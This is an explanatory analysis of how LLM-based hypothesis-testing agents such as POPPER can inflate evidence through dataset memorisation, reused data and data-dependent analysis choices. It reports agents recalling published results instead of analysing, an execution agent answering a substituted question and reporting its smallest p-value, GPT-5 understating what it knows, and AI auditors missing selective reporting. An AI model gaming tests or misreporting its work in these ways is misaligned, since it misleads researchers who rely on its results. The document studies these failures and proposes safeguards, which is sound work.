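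A language model that can list a table's columns hasn't necessarily memorised its rows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both list the column names of a credit dataset from the company FICO, but showed no sign of having memorised its rows. Downloading the dataset requires registration, which may have kept the rows out of the training data.

For well-known statistics, though, a name and a date can be enough. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for past values of economic series without giving it any other data. They compared its answers before and after October 2023, when its training data end:

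| Quantity | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 percentage points | 0.26 percentage points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 percentage points | 0.95 percentage points |
| Monthly change in US jobs | 0.00% (last ten years) | 97.4% |

A column called unemployment_rate with a row for each month could therefore reveal its contents to such a model, while days_late could not.

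A design agent can also snoop without recalling any rows, if it recognises the dataset and remembers what somebody found in it. In pilot runs reported in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some AI analysts recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Tests of row memory would miss this kind of knowledge, which is probably more common than row memory for a database as large as GTEx.

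### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Researchers in finance have studied this question most closely because they often test forecasting methods on past data. If a model's training data includes what happened next, the model may recall the outcome instead of predicting it. They call this look-ahead bias.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore data from after a chosen date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and to forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010, 98.0% for quarters between then and its real training cutoff, and 40% for quarters after that cutoff. The 40% comes from only about five quarters, but 98% is implausibly high for genuine forecasts.

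They also argue that lower accuracy wouldn't have shown that the instruction worked. A model that gives a wrong forecast might be following the instruction, or it might be imitating the mistakes that forecasters made at the time. The same problem applies to a design agent told to ignore published analyses. If it proposes a different test from the published one, it may be ignoring the paper as instructed, or it may be using the paper to avoid a particular result.

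Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can report what they know. They wrote multiple-choice questions about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. To measure knowledge, they left out the numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's value. GPT-5 got 76% of the remaining questions right, compared with about 27% expected by chance. In a separate version where each answer came with a statement about whether the model knew it, GPT-5 chose "I know this value" only 38% of the time. When it said it didn't know, it still picked the right answer 61% of the time.

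Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut the rate at which it claimed prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Asking a design agent whether it recognises a dataset, or telling it to answer as if it doesn't, is therefore a poor safeguard. GPT-5 is over a year old, but there is no obvious reason for a newer model to have less prior knowledge.

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, found that ChatGPT's simulated forecasts of past US inflation were about as accurate as standard methods, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. ChatGPT may have memorised the past figures, but inflation may also have become harder to predict. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that conditions in financial markets also change after the cutoff, so worse performance doesn't by itself prove that the model had memorised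 the earlier results. Changing conditions are a much less plausible explanation for the results of Lopez-Lira and colleagues' recall tests, where the errors before the cutoff were close to zero.

*Fake Date Tests* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by giving models the same economic statistics with either the real date or a false one. The forecasts often changed a lot with the date, which suggests that the models used stored knowledge about the real date. Some of that knowledge could be legitimate, though, since a forecaster in May 2021 also knew that the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

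Look-ahead bias doesn't affect every task. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used GPT-4o-mini to predict credit rating cuts from transcripts of companies' calls with investors. The model's scores were not significantly more predictive before its training cutoff than after it. A model may have memorized the unemployment rate for every month but not which companies had their ratings cut.

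*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures the bias instead of trying to remove it. It estimates how likely a model is to recall each outcome, then checks whether the model's forecasts are more predictive where recall is more likely. A similar check for POPPER would compare how often its proposed tests are significant on familiar and unfamiliar datasets. This would require many datasets of both kinds, and a difference could also arise because familiar datasets contain more real effects.

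### Disguising the data

If a model can't ignore what it learned in training, the library could try to keep it from recognising the dataset. Silvestri and colleagues replaced the Titanic column names with codes such as f1 and f2 and recoded the categories, and accuracy dropped substantially. The drop could be because the models no longer recognised the data, or because the codes didn't show which columns contained ages or ticket prices.

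A design agent has the same problem. It can't propose a sensible test of reminders if it doesn't know which column records them. The library could reword the column names but keep their meaning, for example by using "age of customer" instead of borrower_age, but the combination of columns might still identify the dataset. The hypothesis gives a further clue, because a user who wants to know whether ZAP70 regulates IL-2 has to name both genes.

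Finance researchers have tried hiding company names, with mixed results. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from executives' opening statements on earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of calls for each of seven large technology companies. It also identified the correct quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls. These companies are among the most discussed in the world, so the rates are probably lower for most others. But the model also identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen in one call, from text that contained little besides remarks about sales, production delays and design centers.

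Anonymising transcripts can make a model's predictions worse even when it can't have memorised the outcomes. Wu and colleagues compared original and anonymised transcripts from after the model's training cutoff, and the model predicted rating cuts better from the originals. A drop in performance after anonymising therefore doesn't show that the model had been relying on memory.

### New data or an older model

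The strongest remedy is to use data that didn't exist when the model's training ended, such as the results of a trial that the library runs afterward. This restores the independence that the proof needs, as long as the agents can't search the web for later publications.

Using only data released after the model's training cutoff doesn't help much with existing databases, which are what POPPER was built to use. A new release of the GWAS Catalog still contains the old associations, so only the additions would count as new. The protection also expires, because a later model may have been trained on papers about the same data. Post-cutoff datasets are often small, which leaves less power to detect real effects.

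A model's actual knowledge cutoff can differ from its stated one. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, as its developer stated, but that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. Using only data from after the stated cutoff would have been safe for both models, but would have excluded more than two years of usable data for Llama. The measured cutoffs apply only to US financial facts, so a biologist would have to measure them again with biological facts.

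The alternative is to keep the data and use a model trained only on text from before their release. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models, each trained only on text up to the end of a particular year from 2013 to 2024. In a test that predicted share returns from news headlines, models whose training covered the outcome period had an extra 26.4 basis points (0.264%) of return for each standard deviation of their signal. This is evidence that look-ahead bias can matter even in very small models.

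The main limitation of the DatedGPT models is their size. They have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Qian and colleagues tested one of them and ten other dated models of about that size, and all scored close to chance on financial facts from both before and after their cutoffs. On multiple-choice questions, the models often picked the first option whatever the question was. They are unlikely to be good at designing biology experiments. Even a large dated model would need training data that stops before 2015 to avoid GTEx's main results, so it would also miss over a decade of biology that it could legitimately use.

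### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers who use a language model to label data can keep changing the prompt or settings until they get the result they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, June 2026) proposes a different kind of commitment, in which researchers settle the whole procedure using current models, register it publicly, and run the final analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model isn't out when they register, they can't tune the prompt to it.

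Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models labeled peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or an AI. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. In their own preregistered test, 6 of 7 false effects disappeared. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

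The diary result is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs, which would happen about 31% of the time if it chose at random. Only 44 of the 184 usable results reached that threshold. A combination picked at random would therefore have missed it about 76% of the time, slightly more often than the combinations that had reached it on the previous model.

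The larger problem for a system like POPPER is that the next model will probably have been trained on the same papers and tables as the current one. The proposal usefully stops users from trying different prompts and models until POPPER validates their hypothesis, but it doesn't make the model's training independent of the data.

For an old public database, someone can at least search the literature before accepting the result. If a paper has already reported the same test on the same data, its p-value shouldn't count toward POPPER's total. The search will miss unpublished analyses and results the model picked up indirectly, but it would catch the teenage result in the library example.

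## What leaks back when tests are designed in rounds?

From the second round of a POPPER run onwards, the design agent's prompt lists the earlier tests with their p-values. This gives the agent information about the dataset even if its model learned nothing about it in training. The barrier then protects only the data that the system hasn't used yet.

Huang and colleagues allow this so that the agent can drop an unpromising idea or follow up a good one. This does no harm if the next test uses new data. Suppose the library's trial of 200 borrowers gives a p-value of 0.03, and the agent proposes repeating it with 200 other borrowers. If reminders do nothing, the second trial has a 5% chance of a significant result, whatever the agent learned from the first.

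Suppose the agent then proposes a test at the North branch, which half of the original 200 borrowers use. If the library had fixed this test in advance, its false-positive rate would also be 5%. But the North borrowers supplied half the data behind the first result. Even if reminders do nothing, a first p-value of 0.03 raises the chance that the North test is significant to about 27%, and the agent can take advantage of this without seeing any rows of data.

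### What comes back after each round?

In POPPER or a similar system, four kinds of information can return:

| What comes back | Example from a published run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A p-value | 0.031 for the correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 | How a similar test on the same data would come out |
| A failed test | No p-value for genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity | That the data couldn't support the test |
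| An error message | Duplicate entries in the table for GRAP2's second test | How the table is organised, and sometimes a value from it |
| A "not enough data" reply | LCP2 and IL-2 supposedly missing from GTEx | How many rows meet some condition |

The p-value usually carries the most information, but the design agent also gets a list of failed proposals to avoid. In the printed algorithm, this list includes both drafts that the relevance checker rejected and tests that the execution agent couldn't finish. The rejections reveal nothing about the data, because the checker can't access the data, but the unfinished tests are riskier because something in the data may have kept the agent from finishing them.

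Error messages go to the execution agent, which uses them to fix its code. The design agent in the GRAP2 run doesn't appear to have seen the error about duplicate entries. Forwarding the whole log to the design agent would be less safe, because error messages can contain data. For example, when Python can't convert text to a number, its error message includes the text.

A reply of "not enough data" can reveal the result if the agent counted outcomes to produce it. Suppose the library's execution agent refuses to test any group with fewer than five late returns, and it replies that too few of the reminded borrowers at the South branch were late. The design agent can now make a good guess about which way the result leans at South. It also faces no penalty for learning this, because a failed test doesn't lower the total under POPPER's printed algorithm. Any data that a failed test examined should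 therefore count as used. The library could avoid the leak by basing the reply on the number of South borrowers in each group, which doesn't depend on who was late.

These replies can also be wrong, like the one in the LCP2 run that led to a p-value of 1. In the next round, the design agent checked its new idea against "the previous expression correlation test", as if that test had taken place. It never proposed the correlation again, so the run missed a potentially useful test because of one false reply.

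### Four tests of one correlation

The GRAP2 run shows what can happen when the design agent keeps returning to the same data. The hypothesis was that the gene GRAP2 regulates IL-2, and all four completed tests used the GTEx table of gene activity in different tissues. Huang and colleagues print the p-values and running totals, and the e-values follow from e = 0.5/√p:

| Round | What the test asked | p-value | e-value | Total |
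|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does GRAP2's activity correlate with IL-2's across tissues? | 0.031 | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| 2 | Do tissues without GRAP2 activity also lack IL-2 activity? | 0.183 | 1.17 | 3.32 |
| 3 | Does the correlation remain after adjusting for GAPDH, a gene that is active in most cells? | 0.028 | 2.99 | 9.91 |
| 4 | Is the correlation stronger than IL-2's correlation with random genes? | 0.056 | 2.11 | 20.94 |

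Rounds 1, 3 and 4 all test the same correlation between two genes. Round 2 uses the same activity levels but reduces each one to "present" or "absent". POPPER multiplied the four e-values as if each were a separate piece of evidence, and the product passed the threshold of 10, while the first test alone gives an e-value of only 2.84.

Adjusting for GAPDH in a later test makes it less likely that GRAP2 and IL-2 correlate only because some tissues have more gene activity overall. This helps with the implication assumption, which concerns what a correlation means. But it doesn't reduce the likelihood that the correlation arose by chance, because any chance pattern in the GRAP2 and IL-2 measurements is still there in round 3.

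The fourth test more than doubled the total, though its result is, if anything, a reason to trust the first test less. It compared GRAP2 with 500 randomly chosen genes, and 28 of them (5.6%) correlated with IL-2 at least as strongly as GRAP2 did. In round 1, shuffling the data produced a correlation that strong, in either direction, only about 3.1% of the time. The rate is probably higher for randomly chosen genes because many genes are active in the same tissues.

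After three rounds the total was 9.91, so a further p-value of up to about 0.246 would have taken it past 10. An unrelated test of a true null hypothesis would give a p-value that low about a quarter of the time. Another test of a correlation that had already given p-values of 0.031 and 0.028 was much more likely to. The run had nearly ended in round 3, when 14 of 500 shuffles matched or beat the observed correlation. If only 13 had, the total would have been 10.29.

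POPPER prompts the design agent to avoid redundant tests, but the agent judged redundancy by method. It approved the fourth test because none of the earlier ones had used random genes for comparison. The prompt has no instruction to check whether a test uses new data. All six of the agent's proposals, including the two that the relevance checker rejected, used the GTEx table, although the agent had 22 tables to choose from.

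The good p-value in round 1 may have encouraged the agent to stay with GTEx, but the published runs don't establish this. In the ZAP70 run, the agent moved on to other tables after getting a p-value of 0.0088 from GTEx. In the LCP2 run, it moved on after the mistaken p-value of 1. The GRAP2 run also used a different language model from the LCP2 run (OpenAI's o1 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Three runs are too few to estimate how often agents reuse data, but they show that agents can avoid it.

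The benchmark counts the GRAP2 hypothesis as true, so POPPER's answer was right. An ordinary test at the 10% level, fixed in advance, would also have rejected the null hypothesis on the first p-value alone. POPPER's error was to overstate the evidence. A total of 20.94 would meet even a 5% false-positive limit, which requires a total of 20.

### Why doesn't the theorem cover reused data?

POPPER's error limit depends on the condition that E[eᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁] ≤ 1 when the null sub-hypothesis is true, where Dᵢ₋₁ is the data from earlier rounds. Suppose round i uses only data that are already in Dᵢ₋₁. Those data then determine eᵢ completely, so there is nothing left to average over:

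E[eᵢ | Dᵢ₋₁] = eᵢ.

For a test that reuses old data, the requirement becomes eᵢ ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.25, so the test could satisfy it only by never adding evidence against the null hypothesis. Reusing the data is like betting at the original odds after learning who won the race. The e-values in rounds 2, 3 and 4 of the GRAP2 run were all above 1.

If the agent makes random choices, such as which of several tests to run or how to shuffle the data, the expected value is an average over those choices. The old data still determine the e-value that each choice would give, and the average still has to be at most 1.

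Huang and colleagues' two requirements for choosing a test don't mention reusing data. An agent that runs the same valid test twice on the same data meets both requirements but breaks the condition in the second round. The requirements are enough only if each round uses new data, as Jin's slides specify.

The condition refers to whole datasets, and the code in round 2 of the GRAP2 run had already rearranged the entire GTEx table, so that table was not new in rounds 3 and 4. If we count only the rows that affected a result, the rows for GAPDH and the random genes were arguably new, but the GRAP2 and IL-2 measurements had the same chance variation as in earlier rounds.

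Reusing a table isn't always a problem, though. The proof also works if Dᵢ₋₁ contains only what the system carries forward, such as earlier p-values and failure reports, instead of every row it has touched. Suppose the library randomly assigns reminders to half of its 200 borrowers and separately assigns free renewals to a random half of the same 200. Both tests use the days_late column, but their chance variation comes from two unrelated random assignments. If neither scheme works, the p-value for reminders doesn't help predict the p-value for free renewals, so the library can multiply the e-values. The GRAP2 run fails even this weaker condition, because a p-value of 0.031 for a correlation makes a low p-value likely in any similar test of that correlation.

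### How often would repetition validate a false hypothesis?

The simplest kind of reuse is to run one test n times on the same rows. The false-positive rate for this follows directly from POPPER's formula, although Huang and colleagues don't calculate it. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Every repetition gives the same e-value, so POPPER validates the hypothesis if

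(0.5/√p)ⁿ ≥ 10,

which is the same as

p ≤ 0.25 · 10^(−2/n).

The probability of this is simply the right-hand side. The last column below gives the rate for n tests that each use new data:

| Maximum number of rounds | Same test repeated | New data each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 15.8% | 3.2% |
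| No limit | 25% | 5% |

Repeating the same test pushes the false positive rate toward 25%, because any p-value below 0.25 gives an e-value above 1, and repeatedly multiplying that e-value by itself eventually takes it past the threshold of 10.

POPPER ran at most three or five tests in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Even if it had repeated the same test every time, the false-positive rate would have stayed just inside the 10% limit, but only because the conversion from p-values to e-values is so conservative. The proof doesn't limit the false-positive rate for even two copies of a test, because the average of e² is infinite when the null hypothesis is true. Raising the maximum to ten rounds would remove the protection.

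An agent that reacts to the returned p-values can raise the false-positive rate further. Suppose it can choose between two independent tests on the same data and has at most five rounds. It runs one test, and if the p-value is low enough for five copies to reach 10 (about 0.0995 or less), it repeats that test. Otherwise, it runs the other test for the remaining four rounds. The false-positive rate is then about 16%.

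With unlimited rounds and a large supply of tests, the agent could try new tests until one gave a p-value below 0.25, then repeat that test until the total reached 10. This way it would eventually validate every false hypothesis. The same agent restricted to new data would validate 5% of them.

Real agents are more likely to vary a test than to copy it, and variations do less damage. Four exact copies of GRAP2's first test would have given a total of about 65, compared with the actual total of 20.94. But variations are harder to catch. A program can easily block an identical test, whereas the GRAP2 agent had a plausible reason for considering each of its tests new.

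### Which repairs work?

Reusing data causes two problems. The agent can use earlier results to pick tests that are likely to succeed, and the running total can count the same evidence more than once. The possible repairs don't all address both:

| Repair | Handles tests chosen from earlier results? | Handles double counting? |
|---|---|---|
| New data in each round | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding results from the design agent | Yes | No |
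| Averaging e-values instead of multiplying | No | Yes |
| Hiding results and averaging | Yes | Yes |

Double counting is a problem even if each test has the right false-positive rate. *Data Gluttony* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 simulations of two designs, each with seven tests. The test statistics were highly correlated in one design and independent in the other, because each treatment there had its own control group. The false-positive rate per test was about 5.1% in both. The correlated design was less likely to produce at least one false positive, but more likely to produce several at once. A running product is especially vulnerable to this because several small p-values together take it past 10.

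### New data in each round

The best fix is to test each round on data that no earlier round has used. POPPER could enforce this with ordinary code that records which tables each test reads and rejects any proposal that needs them again. The four proposals in the ZAP70 run would probably have passed, since each named a different source. The GRAP2 run would have had to switch from GTEx to another source after its first test.

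Two tables can describe the same people, so using a different table isn't always enough. ZAP70's fourth test used Genebass, a database of genetic associations calculated from participants in UK Biobank, and its third test was also meant to use UK Biobank data. The third test returned no p-value, so any overlap did no harm in that run, but a program that only compared table names would not have detected it.

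Testing a different outcome doesn't make the data new either. In another example from *Data Gluttony*, researchers compare survival in two groups of patients after one year, then in the same patients after five years. Anyone who died in the first year also counts as dead at five years, so a chance difference in the first comparison tends to carry over into the second.

If there is only one table, the library can split its rows. For example, it could randomly divide its 200 borrowers into four groups of 50 before the first round and use one group per round. Each test then has less power. If reminders really cut late returns from 30% to 20%, a test on 50 borrowers would detect the drop only about one time in eight, compared with about one time in three for all 200. Multiplying the e-values from the four groups recovers some of the lost power.

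Splitting works only if the parts are independent, and splitting the GTEx table by tissue wouldn't achieve that. Tissue is the obvious way to split it, since the table has one activity level per gene for each tissue. But GTEx took many tissues from the same donors, and several are neighbouring parts of the brain, so a pattern that arose by chance in one set of tissues could easily show up in the other. Splitting by donor would be better, but it would require the original measurements for each person.

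When data arrive over time, the system can wait for the next batch. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tests a version of this in which the agent must commit to its analysis before each batch is available.

### Hiding results from the design agent

POPPER could instead show the design agent a list of earlier tests without their p-values. The agent could still avoid repeating them, but it couldn't pursue whichever correlation had looked promising. This would rule out the two-test strategy with a 16% false-positive rate.

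A little information would still reach the agent, because a request for another round means the total hasn't reached 10. After one round, the agent learns only that the first p-value was above 0.0025. That is true 99.75% of the time when the null hypothesis is true, so it gives the agent almost no information.

Hiding results doesn't stop double counting, which is the bigger weakness. An agent that repeats a test five times without ever seeing a result still has the 10% false-positive rate shown in the table of repeated tests. An agent that never saw a p-value could also have proposed GRAP2's four tests at once, and the product would still have been 20.94.

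Hiding results probably reduces power too, because the agent can't learn which approaches are failing. The size of the loss is hard to estimate because Huang and colleagues tested versions of POPPER without the relevance checker and with other ways of combining the evidence, but not one that withheld the p-values.

Another option, between giving full results and giving none, is to add random noise to each answer. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes this approach, and a method called the reusable holdout uses it.

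### Averaging instead of multiplying

Averaging e-values avoids double counting because the average of several copies of a number is that number. For GRAP2, the four e-values average 2.28, which is lower than the 2.84 from the first test alone, so averaging can also dilute good evidence with weaker tests.

A different formula for combining the e-values wouldn't rescue the GRAP2 result. Vovk and Wang prove that, if the e-values can depend on each other in any way, the plain average is essentially the best rule that treats them all equally. Whenever another such rule gives more than 1, the average gives at least as much. A weighted average is also allowed if the weights are set in advance, but it can't exceed the largest e-value, which for GRAP2 was 2.99.

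*Hypothesis testing with e-values* recommends averaging e-values under this kind of arbitrary dependence. For sequential e-values, it recommends a family of betting strategies that includes POPPER's product, but warns that the product can vary a lot from one dataset to another, even when the e-values are independent. Combining p-values instead wouldn't make dependence easier to handle. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that dependence makes p-values hard to combine, whereas there is still a simple way to combine e-values.

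Averaging needs care if the system can stop early. Suppose the first e-value is 10 in 10% of datasets and 0 otherwise, and the second is 20 in a different 5% of datasets and 0 otherwise. Each averages 1, so both are valid. A system that stops as soon as the average so far reaches 10 would stop after one round in 10% of datasets and after two rounds in another 5%, so its false-positive rate would be 15%.

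The solution is to divide the sum of the e-values by the planned number of rounds, even if the system stops early. This amounts to a weighted average with weights set in advance, and *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that such an average is still a valid e-value. With POPPER's maximum of five rounds, the e-values would have to add up to 50. GRAP2's add up to 9.11, which gives a final value of 1.82.

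Averaging e-values doesn't correct for tests chosen from earlier results. Suppose the agent repeats its first test if the p-value was below 0.25, and otherwise runs an unrelated test. When the null hypothesis is true, the second e-value has an expected value of 1.25, with 0.5 from the repeats and 0.75 from the unrelated tests. The average of the two rounds then has an expected value of 1.125, so the guaranteed limit rises from 10% to 11.25%. That is a small violation compared with multiplication, which removes the limit altogether, but a larger choice of related tests would make it worse.

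For a system like POPPER, the most practical approach is probably to average the e-values from tests that share data and multiply the averages from independent datasets. The design agent would have to choose all the tests for one dataset before seeing any of their results, but it could use those results to choose tests for the next dataset. Under this rule, GRAP2's four GTEx tests would have contributed an average e-value of 2.28, provided the agent had chosen them in advance. A single test on an independent table could then have validated the hypothesis with a p-value of about 0.013 or less.

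## Can the agent that runs the test do the snooping?

Yes, POPPER's execution agent can read every row before it decides how to carry out the test. If the data influence those decisions, the p-value can be too small even when the design agent saw only the schema.

### What a test description leaves open

Suppose the design agent proposes testing whether reminders reduce late returns among teenagers. The execution agent still has to settle all of the following:

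| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Teenagers are 13 to 17 | Teenagers are 13 to 19 |
| Threshold | Late means any time past the due date | Late means more than three days past it |
| Covariates | No adjustment | Adjust for branch |
| Statistical test | Shuffle the reminder labels | Fit a regression |
| Missing values | Leave out books nobody has returned yet | Count them as late |
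| Retries | Only if the code crashes | Also if the result looks odd |

The first five choices allow 32 different analyses, all consistent with the proposal. The rule on retries affects how many of them the agent sees before it reports one.

POPPER's real proposals are longer than this but still loose. The first one for GRAP2 was to compute a correlation "in each tissue and/or" an overall one. GTEx's table has only one value per gene in each tissue, so the execution agent couldn't compute a correlation within a tissue and computed a single one across tissues instead. The design agent couldn't have known from the schema that there was only one value, so whoever can see the data needs some freedom to adapt the test.

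The execution agent picks a statistical test to suit the data. Huang and colleagues report that it also sometimes checks the test's assumptions after seeing the result and refines its approach. Careful human analysts do the same, but an analyst who checks assumptions only after a disappointing result will get too many false positives. Under its prompt, the agent must produce a single, rigorous p-value but doesn't have to settle the analysis before looking at the data.

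The LCP2 run shows how much one small choice can matter. In the fourth test, the execution agent had to check whether LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than in others. It printed the gene's activity in all 54 tissues, sorted from highest to lowest, and only then decided which ones were immune. It chose whole blood, the spleen and a laboratory line of lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell), which ranked first, second and fourth. The test gave a p-value of 0.00008, which raised POPPER's total from 0.41 to 22.7.

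An agent that hadn't seen the ranking might well have made the same choice. But those lymphocytes are B cells, and T cells make most IL-2, so counting the lymphocytes with the other tissues would also have been reasonable. The p-value would then have been about 0.0007, and the total would have been 7.7, which is too low to validate the hypothesis. We can't tell from the log whether the ranking influenced the agent.

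In the previous round of the same run, the agent was stricter than it had to be. It found a p-value of 0.000067 for one immune trait and multiplied it by 1,414, the number of traits in the table, to correct for having searched. Without that correction, POPPER would have validated the hypothesis a round earlier.

### The RAB39A false positive

Huang and colleagues also publish a run that validated the false hypothesis that the gene RAB39A regulates IL-2. The total was only 1.07 after two rounds. The design agent then proposed testing whether genetic variants near RAB39A are associated with IL-2-related immune traits.

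The execution agent looked up RAB39A in a table of variants that affect gene activity and found four, all associated with the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, another type of white blood cell. The agent reported the smallest of the four p-values, 2.8 × 10⁻¹³, and POPPER's total jumped to about a million. But the agent had replaced the proposed question with one it could answer from the table. A variant that changes RAB39A's activity is no evidence that RAB39A affects IL-2.

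Huang and colleagues consider the proposal valid and blame the execution agent for implementing it incorrectly and misreading the p-value. Hiding the data from the design agent can't prevent these errors, and the relevance checker can't catch them because it reads only the proposal.

Reporting the smallest p-value made little difference here. Multiplying it by four to correct for the search would have halved the e-value and left a total of about 500,000. But in general, the smallest of four independent p-values gives an average e-value of 1.83 when the null hypotheses are true, above the limit of 1. The execution agent corrected for its search in the LCP2 run but not in this one, so POPPER's error rate depends partly on whether the agent happens to make the correction.

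### Did POPPER's agents p-hack?

To find out why POPPER fails, Huang and colleagues read 20 failed runs and drew up ten categories of failure. They then had OpenAI's o1 model sort 128 failed runs, giving it each log, the wrong conclusion and the right one. They checked 30 of these runs by hand and agreed with 93.3% of o1's labels. The main results were:

| Cause of failure | Share of failed runs |
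|---|---|
| Misread p-value | 35.9% |
| Test unable to address the hypothesis effectively | 28.1% |
| Test not implied by the hypothesis | 17.2% |
| Faulty implementation | 8.6% |
| Failure to find the relevant data | 7.0% |
| Invented data or results | 0.8% |
| P-hacking | None found |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. POPPER misses true hypotheses more often than it validates false ones, so perhaps only about 35 of the 128 failures were false positives, the kind of error p-hacking would produce. Even if o1 missed no cases, finding none in 35 runs is compatible with a true p-hacking rate of up to about 8%. o1 also never reviewed runs in which an agent picked a favourable analysis and validated a hypothesis that happened to be true, because those runs counted as successes.

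Language models also overlook a lot of selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether a model could identify automated research runs that had tried several methods and reported only the one with the best test results. The model caught 32% of them from the finished paper alone and 67% when it could also read the logs and code. It wrongly flagged about a quarter of the clean runs in both cases. o1 never used the p-hacking label in 128 runs, so it was probably applying a much stricter standard and would have missed more borderline cases.

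Newer models have the same difficulty. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) inserted errors into research claims and asked AI auditors to find them using the records of the work. Auditors running on GPT-5.6-Sol missed some of the errors, partly because the relevant evidence was hard to find in the records.

Even someone who read the logs perfectly couldn't rule out forking paths. If the agent looks at the data, picks the more promising of two tests and runs only that one, the log contains a single reasonable test.

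Other evidence on unprompted p-hacking is mixed. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies as showing that automated research systems often p-hack without human direction. But Miao and colleagues say one of these studies, by Asher and colleagues, found only modest shifts unless the prompt explicitly pushed the agent. Huang and colleagues' analysis is reasonable evidence that blatant p-hacking was rare in POPPER, but it can't show that the execution agent made its choices independently of the data.

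### How far can these choices move a result?

Bertran and colleagues measured this with the hypothesis and the estimand (the exact quantity to estimate) fixed in advance, much as a careful design agent might fix them. Their three datasets covered red cards in football, AI help for programmers (from a randomised trial), and television news and political views. Agents based on four language models analysed each dataset, each prompted with one of five personas that set the analyst's attitude. The personas ranged from a sceptic who expected the hypothesis to be false to an analyst told to maximise the evidence for it by any means.

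An AI auditor read the full transcripts of 4,946 analyses and judged 3,303 of them valid. Changing the persona from the most sceptical to the most confirmation-seeking raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with just over a fifth from the others. These rejections reduced the effect of the persona but didn't remove it.

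The gap of 34 to 66 points measures how much leeway the data gave a determined analyst, and an honest one would use much less. Telling the agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Miao and colleagues found a larger effect from beliefs alone. Their four questions covered immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenage mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph stating one of two opposing beliefs and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but no instruction to p-hack or reach a particular result. They ran 20 agents per belief on each question and compared only the reports that passed an AI review.

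On immigration, the average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 0.020, which is 72% of the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to break any link with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained. They found similar gaps when they specified in advance which quantity to estimate.

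The agents' beliefs affected the results in two ways that are visible in the logs. First, they affected which models each agent tried, because it saw the results of one round before choosing models for the next. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but their later results diverged. For example, two agents saw similar small negative associations between immigration and welfare support, and reacted in different but defensible ways. The anti-immigration agent treated the associations as consistent evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them and adjusted for those differences. Second, the beliefs affected which model each agent finally reported, which tended to fit its belief better than the average model from its last round.

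This may explain why beliefs mattered less in Bertran and colleagues' study, where agents didn't have to fit 100 models and choose one. POPPER's execution agent has no assigned belief and usually carries out one test at a time, so it is closer to the first of Miao and colleagues' rounds than to the tenth. Each retry after a completed test moves it closer to the tenth. The agent also sees the main hypothesis, which it doesn't need to run a well-specified test.

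Miao and colleagues propose checking a finished analysis with an m-value, the probability that another acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. Their agents produced 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration data for about $100. The middle 95% of results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of the agents' range, possibly because human researchers try different things from agents. A low m-value would be a good reason to look more closely at an execution agent's choices, though an unusual analysis may still be the best one.

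### How often do agents get the p-value right?

An execution agent can also produce a bad p-value without any search. The benchmark in *Fisher-R1*, called P-Bench, has 425 tasks based on published economics and biology papers and on biostatistics teaching materials. GPT-5.4's results, averaged over three attempts, were:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision on whether to reject the null hypothesis | 92.9% | 58.3% |
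| Correct decision and a p-value close to the reference | 64.7% | 30.5% |

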